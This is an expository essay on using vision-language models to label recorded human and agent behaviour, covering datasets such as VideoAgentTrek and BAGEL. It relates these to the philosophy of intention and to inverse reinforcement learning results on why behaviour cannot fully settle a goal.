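A VLM can also label human play without writing an instruction. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) recorded a person's key presses and 25,000 frames of play in Trackmania, a racing game. This is about 21 minutes of driving at 20 frames per second. They asked the VLM Qwen-3.5 the same three questions for every six frames (0.3 seconds), instead of looking for the start and end of tasks. The questions were whether the car was in the middle of the road, whether it was moving forward, and whether it was hitting the side barriers. Qwen-3.5 answered each with a probability from 0 to 100%. They report no filtering of the answers, and they interpolated between them to get a value for every frame.

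They then added up the values for each question $j$ over the next 1.5 seconds:

$$r_j(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{30}\gamma^k\,\hat R_j(t+k).$$

Here $\hat R_j(t)$ is the value at frame $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later frames slightly less weight. A car that stays in the middle of the road throughout scores 26.8 on the first question, and one that never enters the middle scores 0.

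The agent received the three totals along with recent frames and key presses, and learned to predict the driver's next keys. After training, the researchers could request a driving style by entering the totals they wanted. The totals are outcome labels, so even a recording of an accidental collision is a valid example of how to hit a barrier. But they don't show whether a driver is keeping to the middle of the road or only crossing it on the way into a curve.

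Over 100 runs, the car spent 43% of the time in the middle of the road when asked to and 37% when asked to do the opposite. The labels therefore had some effect, but an agent trained by plain behaviour cloning, without labels, spent 45% of the time there. That agent also hit the barriers only 5% of the time, compared with 9% and 11% for the two requested styles. Schmid and Frosio found that the styles differed clearly in the first curve but that the difference tended to disappear later. They suspect that small errors built up until the agent reached situations unlike its training data. The barrier labels have a further weakness, because a collision can be over in a few frames and there was only one answer for every six frames.

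### Reasons for clicks in tutorial videos

For computer use, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, built a complete pipeline that starts from YouTube tutorials. They collected about 55,000 videos, roughly 10,000 hours in total. Using a small detection model, they kept only stretches of at least six seconds in which a mouse cursor was visible in at least 80% of the frames. This left 7,377 hours, and they processed 39,000 videos in the later steps.

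YouTube videos contain no record of clicks or keystrokes. To recover them, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. One detects each action and when it starts and ends, and the other fills in details such as the position of a click or the text typed. The training examples came from *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open project on computer-use agents. Its recording tool stores the screen video together with the time of every mouse and keyboard event.

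On 23 hours of held-out recordings, the first model found 80% of scrolls, 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of key presses such as shortcuts. Human reviewers judged the second model's output correct for 66% of 500 actions from unseen tutorials. Scrolling is easy to detect because the whole page moves, but the movement does not show whether the person was reading, searching or fidgeting. The finished dataset has no action type for waiting, so a pause to read a paragraph or let a download finish does not appear as a separate step.

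GPT-5 then writes a reason for each action. It receives the type and details of the action, screenshots from before and after it, and a transcript of the narration from one minute before to one minute after. The prompt requires a short description of the action and a first-person "thought" of four to eight sentences, including what the presenter wants to accomplish and why now. It also requires GPT-5 to avoid hedging, treat speech as a "weak hint for why", and rely on the screenshots if they conflict with the speech.

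The screenshots are a sensible source for what happened, but the narration is often the best evidence of why. If a presenter says "I'll try this menu, though I doubt it's in here", the screenshots alone would suggest that they meant to open that menu, but would not show their doubt. GPT-5's input also includes what happened next, which the presenter did not know. One example thought in the paper is "scroll to bring the 'Settings' button into view". The screenshots would look the same if the user had been looking for something else and the button happened to appear. A labeller instructed not to hedge cannot express that uncertainty.

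Tutorial presenters also have a different goal from the one they demonstrate. Someone who fills in a flight search for viewers wants to show them how it works and may have no plans to travel. The demonstrated goal, "search for a flight", is more useful for training than the presenter's real goal.

The pipeline produced 1.52 million steps, an average of 39 per video, compared with 18.6 per task in AgentNet, the *OpenCUA* dataset. The labels explain individual steps, and GPT-5 does not write an instruction for the whole video. In the first stage of training, the agent learned to predict both the thoughts and the actions in this data, so here too it learned to produce the invented reasons. The second stage used demonstrations that people had annotated.

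Lu and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. With the second stage alone, it completed 9.3% of the tasks. Adding the video data raised this to 14.1% with up to 20 actions per task and 15.8% with up to 50. The 15.8% figure comes from a single run, in which the agent completed 24 more tasks than it did without the video data under the same limit. Lu and colleagues did not test a version with the actions alone, so their experiments do not show whether the thoughts helped.

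On AgentNetBench, which scores individual steps, the share of correct steps rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. But the agent's success rate at ending a task at the right point fell from 58.8% to 23.7%. This may be because the videos came without a task instruction, so nothing in the data marked a task as complete.

This was a small model from 2025, and computer-use agents have changed since. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a broader class of agents, including the one in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that can choose methods other than the mouse and keyboard. Its own design relies heavily on running code. Recordings of these agents may be even harder to label from the screen, since a short script can replace dozens of clicks and little of what it does may be visible.

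### Labelling an agent that had no task

In the first round of *BAGEL* (2024), by Murty, Manning and colleagues, a language model explores a web page without a goal or an instruction. The same model, with a different prompt, then labels what it did. It uses only text, namely the page's code before and after, the list of actions and a summary of what each action changed. The labeller is prompted to "guess the instruction that was given to the agent", although the agent had none.

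The model next tries to follow the label on the web page, producing a new trajectory, and the labeller writes an instruction for it. Another prompt rates how well the trajectory fulfils the instruction. If the rating is high enough, the pair joins the demonstrations. Otherwise the loop continues, for up to five rounds.

Murty and colleagues describe the effect of repeated rounds with this equation, in which $p_k(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ after $k$ rounds and $g'$ is an instruction:

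$$p_k(\tau)=\sum_{\tau',g'}p_{k-1}(\tau')\;p_{\text{label}}(g'\mid\tau')\;p_{\text{agent}}(\tau\mid g').$$

The new probability of $\tau$ is a sum over every trajectory $\tau'$ that the previous round could have produced and every instruction the labeller could give it. Each term is the product of three probabilities: that the previous round produces $\tau'$, that the labeller writes that instruction for $\tau'$, and that the agent produces $\tau$ when it follows the instruction.

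Suppose the explorer opens a calendar on a booking page, clicks back and forth between months and happens to stop on 14 December. The labeller writes "Choose 14 December", and the agent carries this out without the detours. Over several rounds, the loop favours behaviour that the labeller can describe and the agent can execute, regardless of what the explorer wanted.

That omission does no harm here, because the explorer had no goal for the labeller to misidentify. If the loop started from a recording of a person, it could lead away from what the person was trying to do, because after the first round it replaces their behaviour with the agent's. In later rounds, the loop also doesn't keep the instruction that the agent was following. It stores the label that the labeller wrote after seeing the trajectory, which may differ from that instruction.

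Murty and colleagues put the demonstrations in the agent's prompt as examples and did not train the agent on them. On ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages for testing agents, the average score rose from 46.8 without demonstrations to 53.0 with a single round of labelling and 61.0 with the full loop. The researchers also identified by hand the demonstrations that had passed the automatic rating but failed to achieve their instructions, and removing these added another 7 points.

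Matching labels correctly to behaviour mattered less on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as databases. The demonstrations raised the score from 40.9 to 42.2. When the researchers shuffled the instructions among the retrieved examples, the score was still 41.4, so some of the benefit came from the valid actions themselves. Correctly labelled demonstrations could also differ from the test tasks. Every demonstration for the flight-booking page booked a flight in December, while the test dates were spread more evenly.

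OS-Genesis, a later system for graphical interfaces, also works backwards from interactions to tasks, which its developers call reverse task synthesis. Lu and colleagues list its dataset as having 2,451 tasks averaging 6.4 steps, far shorter than their own tutorial recordings.

### A deleted email draft

A recording of office work might show a user opening a spreadsheet, copying a figure into an email and deleting the draft. At least three purposes could explain these actions, and different evidence would support each.

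| Purpose | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Send the figure to a colleague, but then abandon the plan | An earlier message asks for the figure, or the draft has a recipient. Later, the user corrects the spreadsheet and starts a new email. |
| Keep the figure at hand for use elsewhere | The draft has no recipient, and the user enters the same number in another window before deleting it. |
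| Find out how the figure looks in an email | The user pastes it several times with different formatting, and a later email uses one of the formats. |

Most of this evidence lies before or after the three actions, so a labeller with the whole morning's recording has a better chance of inferring the user's intent than one with a short clip. If the user abandoned the email because the colleague phoned, even the whole recording may not be enough.

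A labeller that receives only the first and last screens might find almost no change, as with the robot arm that lifts a can and puts it back. In the tutorial pipeline, the detector would probably miss the copying if the user pressed a keyboard shortcut, and GPT-5 would still have to give a reason for deleting the draft, without narration. *BAGEL*'s prompt requires every action to contribute to the instruction, which suggests a label such as "Copy the total into an email, then delete the draft." Hardly anyone would give an agent that instruction, even though it could carry it out perfectly.

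Dividing the recording into short spans, as in SIMA 2, would give the labels "open the spreadsheet", "copy the figure into an email" and "delete the draft". All three are true under every purpose in the table, and each span correctly demonstrates its label. A single label for the whole recording is riskier, even if it gets the intent right. If the user meant to send the figure, "Email the figure to a colleague" names the correct goal, but an agent trained on the recording with that label would learn to finish the task by deleting the draft.

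## Description, outcome and intention

Whether a label is correct depends on what it is meant to describe. For the recording of the deleted email, "Delete the draft" correctly describes what happened, while "Email the figure to a colleague" may correctly describe what the user wanted. A hindsight label can describe how the actor moved, what the actor brought about, the instruction that would have produced the behaviour, or what the actor was trying to do. Each needs its own test, shown here for the label "put a can in the bin".

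| What the label states | "Put a can in the bin" is true if |
|---|---|
| Movement | The hand or gripper carried a can to the bin and let go, wherever the can ended up. |
| Outcome | A can that was outside the bin is inside it at the end of the recording, because of something the actor did. |
| Instruction | A competent person who heard these words at the start, and wanted to comply, could be expected to act much as the actor did, from start to finish. |
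| Intent | The actor was trying to get a can into the bin, whether or not it got there. |

The instruction test is hypothetical, since nobody needs to have given the instruction. It is close to what Lynch and Sermanet asked of their annotators and what Figure asked of its VLM. It is the least exact of the four tests, because people differ in how they would follow the same words, but it distinguishes cases that the other tests treat as the same. If the lid of the bin is jammed and the actor gives up after several tries, the label is false as an outcome but true as an instruction, because a competent person could have done no more. If the actor puts one of three cans in the bin and then stops, "Clear the table" is false as an instruction, because a competent person would have carried on.

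### One action under many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man working a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. All four descriptions fit the same action, but he may not know that they all do. Anscombe's test is to ask him for his reasons with the question "Why are you doing that?" The action is intentional under a description if the question applies to the action described that way. The question does not apply if he can answer "I did not know I was doing that." So if he does not know that the water is poisoned, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally.

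When a man pumping water is asked "Why?", his answers are often further descriptions of the same action, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and pumping because he is refilling the water supply. Each description gives the intention behind the one before it, so one recording can have several true intent labels. The label "pump water" is not wrong just because the man also wanted to refill the supply. How many of these intentions a labeller can identify depends on the evidence. A camera pointed at the pump shows the arm and the water, but not where the pipe leads or what is in the water.

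Donald Davidson gives a simpler example in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. He analyses a person's reason for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action, under a particular description, is of that kind. Here, the person wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. That explains why they flipped the switch, but not why they alerted the prowler. If a security camera had recorded the scene, "alert the prowler" would be correct as a label for the outcome but not for the person's intent.

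This difference matters when a labeller rewords a label. Oedipus struck a man intentionally, but he didn't know the man was his father, so he struck his father unintentionally. Similarly, if the leftmost can is also the one nearest the window, changing "remove the left can" to "remove the can nearest the window" keeps a true outcome label true. The same change may make a true intent label false, because the person may never have noticed the window. Pipelines that add visual details to short instructions are therefore safer if people read the results as outcomes. Davidson explains why most such details have nothing to do with intent. Someone who wants to turn on the light would be satisfied by any of countless ways of doing so, but their action happens at one exact moment and in one exact way.

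He also observes that describing an action by its purpose presents it as an effect, while describing it by its outcome presents it as a cause. An outcome label concerns what the movement led to, which the video often shows, whereas an intent label concerns what led to the movement, which took place in the actor's mind, perhaps before the recording began.

Another of Anscombe's examples is even closer to hindsight labelling. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list includes eggs but he buys none, any mistake is in the shopping, not in the list. If the detective's list includes eggs that the man did not buy, the list is wrong. A command is like the shopper's list and a hindsight label is like the detective's, but training uses the label as if it had been a command.

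The substitution works as long as the detective records accurately, because a second shopper could use his list to buy the same things. But if he sees flour and sugar and writes "ingredients for a cake", he is guessing at the shopper's list, and a second shopper might buy eggs and butter too.

### Hard cases

Suppose the can hits the rim of the bin and rolls across the floor, and the actor walks away. "Put a can in the bin" correctly describes the movement and the intent, but not the outcome. It is also false as an instruction, because a competent person following it would have picked the can up and tried again. Such failures are easy to mislabel because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out, saying that someone is doing something does not imply that they will succeed. A person can be crossing the road when a car hits them on the first step. Likewise,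 the caption "the robot is putting a can in the bin" can be true of a recording in which the can never goes in, and a labeller that turns the caption into an instruction hides the failure.

In an accident, the actor may not have done anything at all. Davidson distinguishes three ways of spilling coffee. A person can spill it on purpose, can deliberately empty a cup that they think contains tea, or can spill it because someone jogs their hand. In the second case, spilling the coffee is still the person's action, though not an intentional one, and "spill the coffee" is a true outcome label. In the third, the spill is not the person's action, so the label fails the outcome test as well. The same is true of a robot recording in which a bystander bumps the arm.

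Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" to fly to England, when the plane is going to London, Ontario. Someone who made the same mistake on a booking site would leave a screen recording that looks like a successful booking. The label "Book a flight to London, Ontario" would describe the outcome correctly and make the recording a sound demonstration. The label "Book a flight to London, England" would describe the user's intent correctly, but an agent trained on it would learn to choose the wrong city.

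Whether a foreseen side effect counts as intentional depends on which theory of intention the annotators accept. In one version of the pump example, the man knows that the water is poisoned but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job of pumping. For Anscombe, the poisoning is then not intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention holds instead that he poisons the household intentionally, even though he does not intend to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further and counted every foreseen consequence of a voluntary action as intended, a definition that Anscombe attacked.

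The same disagreement can arise over ordinary recordings. Suppose someone tips a tray of leftovers into the bin, knowing that an empty can on the tray will go in too. "Put a can in the bin" is true as an outcome but false as an instruction, since someone given it would pick out the can and leave the food. It is true as an intent on Sidgwick's definition, but not if intent means the goal the person was pursuing, which did not include the can. Two annotators with different definitions could therefore agree on everything that happened, including what the person knew, and still disagree about the label.

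Asking the actor does not always establish what they intended. Anscombe held that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves at the time. A player who killed a guard to get a key intended to kill the guard, even if the player's description of the session mentions only the key.

When a person changes their mind, one recording contains two intents. Suppose a person carries a can towards the bin, notices that the can is half full and puts it back on the table. They were trying to throw it away for the first few seconds and to put it back after that. No intent label is true of the whole recording. "Pick up the can and put it back" passes the instruction test, but the person never planned to do that. A labeller would therefore have to say which part of the recording each label covers.

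*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) quotes a passage in which Anscombe allows that an intention can be complete even if the person does nothing to carry it out, because they are prevented or change their mind. A user who deletes a draft because the phone rings may still intend to send the figure that afternoon, whereas a user who deletes it after deciding against sending the figure does not. The two recordings can be the same up to the point where they end.

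An action done on a whim can still be intentional, since Anscombe accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer to "Why?". Davidson takes "for no reason" to mean that the person had no reason beyond wanting to do it. If an operator recording play data drops a can in the bin on a whim, "put a can in the bin" is true on all four tests, but "tidy the room" is false as an intent. Exploratory play may therefore have no larger purpose and still be full of small intentions. An operator who pulls a drawer to find out whether it opens has yet another goal, which they achieve even if the drawer is locked. Intent is absent only when a program chooses clicks at random, though the other three kinds of label can still be true.

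When an action is a step in a longer plan, the intended result may come long after the recording ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention contrasts turning on the oven with buying flour and eggs the week before in order to bake. The label "bake a cake" could correctly describe the shopper's intent, even though a video of the shopping trip would show no baking. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory the entry discusses, plans are also typically partial, and people fill in the rest as circumstances change. Someone who throws away the leftmost can may mean to clear the table without having decided whether the other cans should go in the bin or the fridge. The label "throw away all three cans" would then be more specific than anything the person intended.

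### Does a labeller need the intent at all?

People who train robots could reasonably reply that the actor's intent does not matter to them. They want a policy that puts cans in bins when asked, and a recording of a can going into a bin can help teach that, whatever the actor intended. Behaviour cloning does not use intent, and Sumers and colleagues used episodes in which an agent was only trying to lift something to teach it to lift particular objects. Outcome labels are also easier to check than intent labels, because a second labeller can compare them with the recording, which often does not show what the actor intended.

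This argument is strong for short recordings of successful behaviour, but weaker when the actor failed. If the can lands on the floor, the accurate outcome label is "drop a can on the floor beside the bin". That is a valid instruction, but few people will want to give it. The label also leaves out that most of the recording shows a good way of approaching the bin. Developers can avoid the problem by discarding failed attempts, as the teleoperators in Xiao and colleagues' work did. But sorting failures from successes requires knowing what the actor was trying to do. Those teleoperators knew because they were following commands. With play data or internet video, whoever sorts the recordings has to judge what the actor intended.

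Lucky successes are a problem even when the label correctly describes both the outcome and the intent. Davidson borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman meant to kill the victim, and his shot caused the death, but a recording of it would be a poor demonstration of marksmanship. A more ordinary case is a carelessly thrown can that bounces off the wall into the bin. The instruction test can exclude both cases, because a competent person would not normally try to get the result that way.

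Luck matters in behaviour cloning because the method copies the recorded action, which may not have been a sensible choice for the outcome on the label. Hindsight experience replay can make good use of missed shots because it uses how the world responded to an action, and can learn from further experience that another action works better. Intent is useful evidence of whether an action was sensible, because people mostly choose actions that tend to bring about what they want. An intended result is therefore more likely than an accidental one to follow when a robot copies the movement. How much a few lucky episodes damage a trained policy is a separate, empirical question.

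Outcome labels also leave out the manner of acting. One person may carry a glass to a shelf slowly because it is full, and another because they are tired. "Put the glass on the shelf" is true of both recordings. A labeller could add "slowly", but any recording has many details of manner, such as which hand the person used or which way they walked round the table. Knowing the purpose helps a labeller decide which details belong in the instruction. In a large and varied collection, outcome labels may still be enough, because accidental details plausibly vary across recordings while purposeful ones recur. This defence is less convincing for a collection with only a few operators, because their personal habits recur as well.

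These objections show that a training label should name something that happened (the outcome test) and that the recorded behaviour should be a sensible way of bringing it about (the instruction test). If the manner matters, the label has to mention it too. The objections don't show that a label has to state the actor's intent. Knowing the actor's intent helps a labeller meet these conditions, but a label can also meet them by naming a goal the actor never had.

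Outcome labels mislead when somebody reads them as evidence of what people want. The labels for Davidson's example would suggest that people who come home at night want to alert prowlers. A software company that counted such labels to decide which tasks to automate might conclude that its users often want to write an email and delete it. This reading is broader than even Sidgwick's definition of intention, because it includes consequences that the actor did not foresee. Removing failures and lucky successes would not fix the problem, because an outcome label does not record what the actor wanted.

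### What each use requires

The standard for a label should therefore depend on its purpose.

| Use of the label | Test it has to pass |
|---|---|
| Teaching a model how movements look or which motor commands produce them | Movement |
| Teaching a model to predict or bring about changes in a scene | Outcome |
| Teaching a policy to carry out commands | Outcome and instruction, including the manner where it matters |
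| Teaching an agent to recognise that a task is finished | Outcome, at the moment the recording ends |
| Working out how to finish something a user has started | Intent |
| Learning what people want or prefer | Intent |

Thoughts like those Gemini wrote for SIMA 2 and GPT-5 wrote for *VideoAgentTrek* can have to meet different standards depending on their use. If the agent only uses a thought to choose its next action, the thought only needs to be a good reason for the recorded action, even if the human demonstrator never had it. If a researcher reads the same thought to learn why the demonstrator clicked, it has to describe the demonstrator's actual intent.

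A label made for one use can cause problems when it is reused for another. "Remove the left can" is a sound training instruction even if the person took that can only because it was nearest. But if a developer uses the same label to train a household assistant on that person's preferences, the assistant may learn that the person likes the left side of the table clear. Dataset developers could prevent this by storing the outcome and the supposed intent in separate fields, and leaving the intent blank where the evidence does not support one.

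## Why behaviour does not settle the intent

Anyone who has to fill in an intent field or leave it blank needs a measure of how well the recording supports each possible goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides one. For a goal $g$ and a trajectory $\tau$,

$$P(g\mid\tau)=\frac{P(\tau\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(\tau\mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

The prior $P(g)$ is the probability that the actor had goal $g$, estimated before watching the recording. The likelihood $P(\tau\mid g)$ is the probability that an actor with that goal would behave as recorded. The posterior $P(g\mid\tau)$ is the probability of the goal after watching. It equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the sum of these products over all goals. That sum is the same for every goal, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

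### One recording, three goals

We can apply the rule to the can recording only if the three goals exclude one another. Here, "throw away a can" means that the person wanted one can gone and did not care which, "remove the left can" means that only the leftmost would do, and "clear the table" means that all three had to go. Someone who doesn't care which can goes picks the leftmost with probability 1/3. Someone clearing the table also starts there with probability 1/3, but if we assume that half of such recordings run long enough to show a second can being removed, the probability of seeing only the leftmost can removed is 1/6. Someone who wants the leftmost can gone always takes it.

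The priors depend on where the recording comes from. The table uses invented priors for an ordinary kitchen and for a laboratory where operators practise commands about left and right.

| Goal | Likelihood | Kitchen prior | Kitchen posterior | Laboratory prior | Laboratory posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away a can | 1/3 | 0.6 | 57% | 0.3 | 16% |
| Clear the table | 1/6 | 0.3 | 14% | 0.2 | 5% |
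| Remove the left can | 1 | 0.1 | 29% | 0.5 | 79% |

For the kitchen, the products of likelihood and prior are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, which add up to 0.35. The posterior probability of "throw away a can" is therefore 0.2/0.35, or 57%. The recording nearly triples the probability of "remove the left can", but "throw away a can" remains the best guess. In the laboratory, the same recording makes "remove the left can" clearly the most probable intent. Even a labeller that recognises cans and bins perfectly cannot choose between these answers without knowing where the recording was made.

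A dataset normally keeps only the most probable label. Among 1,000 kitchen recordings like this one, "throw away a can" would be the correct goal for about 571. The other 429 would be labelled with the wrong intent, and the two less probable goals would not appear in the dataset. Drawing each label at random in proportion to the posteriors would keep all three goals, but only 43% of the labels would be right. Storing all three goals with their probabilities avoids both problems.

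Even then, the calculation covers only the goals that someone listed. If the person was testing whether the lid of the bin closes properly and nobody listed that goal, it gets a probability of zero. The likelihoods are also guesses about how people act on their goals. For example, they might assume that a person picks a can at random, which would be wrong for someone who always takes the nearest one.

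### What unlimited data would leave open

More recordings of the same person would help, but proofs from inverse reinforcement learning show that some uncertainty would remain even with an unlimited supply. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for the reward functions that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. A reward function assigns a number to what happens and represents what the actor wants.

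Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assume that the actor behaves optimally and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows the entire policy $\pi$ and how the environment responds to each action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

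$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the total reward the actor can expect from state $s'$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The condition means that the actor's choice leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition always holds, so any behaviour is optimal for an actor who wants nothing.

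According to Armstrong and Mindermann, early algorithms dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That preference is sensible, but it comes from the researchers, not the data. Sentences used as labels have the same problem. Lynch and Sermanet wanted an instruction that makes the trajectory optimal, but "do whatever you like" makes every trajectory optimal. Few labellers would write that, but "move the arm" is nearly as uninformative and fits almost every robot recording.

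*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards cannot be told apart using different kinds of data. It assumes a finite environment, unlimited data and an actor who chooses actions as the observer believes they do. The actor may always choose the best action, or may only choose better actions more often. Occasional mistakes reveal more about the actor's rewards, because their frequency shows how much worse the actor considers the other actions. Even so, two kinds of ambiguity remain in every situation the actor can reach.

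One of them is harmless for labels. A technique called potential shaping changes a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$, slightly below one, reduces the weight of later rewards. Let $\Phi$ be 1 while a can is in the person's hand and 0 otherwise. The person then gets a bonus of $\gamma$ for picking the can up, pays $1-\gamma$ for each further step of holding it, and pays 1 for letting go. With later rewards discounted, these amounts cancel exactly. Someone who enjoys picking up cans and dislikes parting with them to this degree behaves just like someone who feels neither. But both want the can in the bin, so the same sentence describes what each is trying to achieve.

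With the other ambiguity, the correct label can be a different sentence. Suppose a person throws cans at a bin from across the room and hits it half the time. A reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss averages 0.5 per throw, and so does the reverse. If the person cares only about where the can lands, no number of recordings from that spot can distinguish "throw the can into the bin" from "throw the can past the bin". If someone moves the bin closer, so that nine throws in ten go in, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and a person who wants to miss has much less reason to throw.

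The even odds make this example artificial, but Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. If the environment responds to actions differently than it did when the observer collected the data, a reward that perfectly explained the old behaviour may be almost arbitrary in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the result of an action, as they do for the throws.

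Recordings of an optimal actor also give little evidence of what the actor would do in situations it never enters. When a user always finds the download button on the first screen, their recordings fit "download the report" and "get the sales figures by any means" equally well, although the two goals would lead to different behaviour if the button were missing.

The actor's intent can stay unsettled if the only aim is to act optimally in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that any reward fitting the full optimal policy is enough for this, because all such rewards have the same best actions. This suggests that a label for training a policy does not have to state the actor's intent. The result does not guarantee that such a reward will predict what the person would do in a different kitchen.

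### When the actor's competence is unknown

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the actor turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy $\pi$, and looks for pairs that satisfy

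$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The person with the cans may want the can in the bin and act sensibly, or want it to stay on the table and always choose the worst way of keeping it there. They may instead care only about making exactly these movements, or want nothing and act from habit. Watching them in other kitchens would not help, because each explanation includes a planner that produces the same policy there too.

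Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not settle the intent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward also adds very little code, so the explanation that the person always fails on purpose is about as simple as the explanation that they act sensibly.

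The proof relies on a programming language that expresses such steps briefly, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

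Labellers face the problem underlying these explanations, because they have to judge the actor's competence and goal together. The strangest of the explanations, however, have little to do with labelling. A VLM does not search for the shortest program, and it would be unlikely to label the can recording "keep the can on the table". The explanation that the person cares only about the movements corresponds to a movement label, which can be correct.

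For example, a gripper in a play recording closes on empty air beside a block. The operator may have tried to grasp the block and missed, or may have closed the gripper there deliberately. Suppose the prior probability is 95% for an attempted grasp and 5% for a deliberate close, and that a deliberate close always looks like this. If the operator is a beginner who misses this way in 30% of grasps, the probability of a failed grasp is 85%. For an expert who misses this way in 1% of grasps, it is 16%. The better label depends on the operator's skill, which the clip does not show.

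### Inverse planning as a reply

Despite these results, people routinely infer one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that the central assumption is that people plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given what they believe about the world. An observer can then work out how someone with each possible goal would probably act, and use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions.

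A common way to make "approximately rationally" precise is

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)},$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ for someone with goal $g$. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and with a large $\beta$ they nearly always choose the best action.

Under this assumption, the effort a person makes is evidence of their intent. Suppose the leftmost can is the hardest to reach, so taking it is worth two points less than taking the nearest can, and taking the middle one is worth one point less. With $\beta=1$, a person who only wants one can gone now takes the leftmost with a probability of 9% instead of 33%. If a person clearing the table chooses a first can in the same way, the kitchen priors give a 60% probability for "remove the left can" and 32% for "throw away a can", so the best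 guess is now "remove the left can" instead of "throw away a can". The strength of this conclusion depends on how rational the person is assumed to be. With $\beta=2$, the probability of "remove the left can" would rise to 89%.

Inverse planning also explains why a goal is more useful than a description of movements. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used the model in a simple animated world to infer an agent's goal and predict what it would do in new situations or under new constraints. The model accounted qualitatively for several kinds of human inference. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) tested several versions of it in two behavioural experiments, which covered judgements made during an action and judgements made afterwards, the kind needed for hindsight labelling.

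The theorems are compatible with the psychology because they show only that behaviour alone cannot rule out absurd explanations. Ordinary explanations may still usually be right. But a model that matches human judgements explains how observers reach them, and does not show whether those judgements are right about the actor. If two annotators both assume that operators take the easiest can, they will agree even when the operator took the leftmost can out of habit. Such shared assumptions are probably accurate for people doing housework, but they are less reliable for an operator trying out a robot arm or a tutorial presenter who demonstrates a flight booking without making one.

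### Evidence that narrows the choice

Repeated recordings help if the person keeps the same goal. In the original kitchen example, with a random choice of can, the probability of "remove the left can" is 29% after one recording. It rises to 57% if the person takes only the leftmost can on a second day, and to 81% after a third such recording.

However, a person who doesn't care which can they throw away but always works from left to right would produce the same recordings. If the calculation took this habit into account, "throw away a can" would stay six times as probable as "remove the left can" however often the episode was repeated. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that mistakes that follow a pattern mislead the inference if the observer treats them as random. More data then makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

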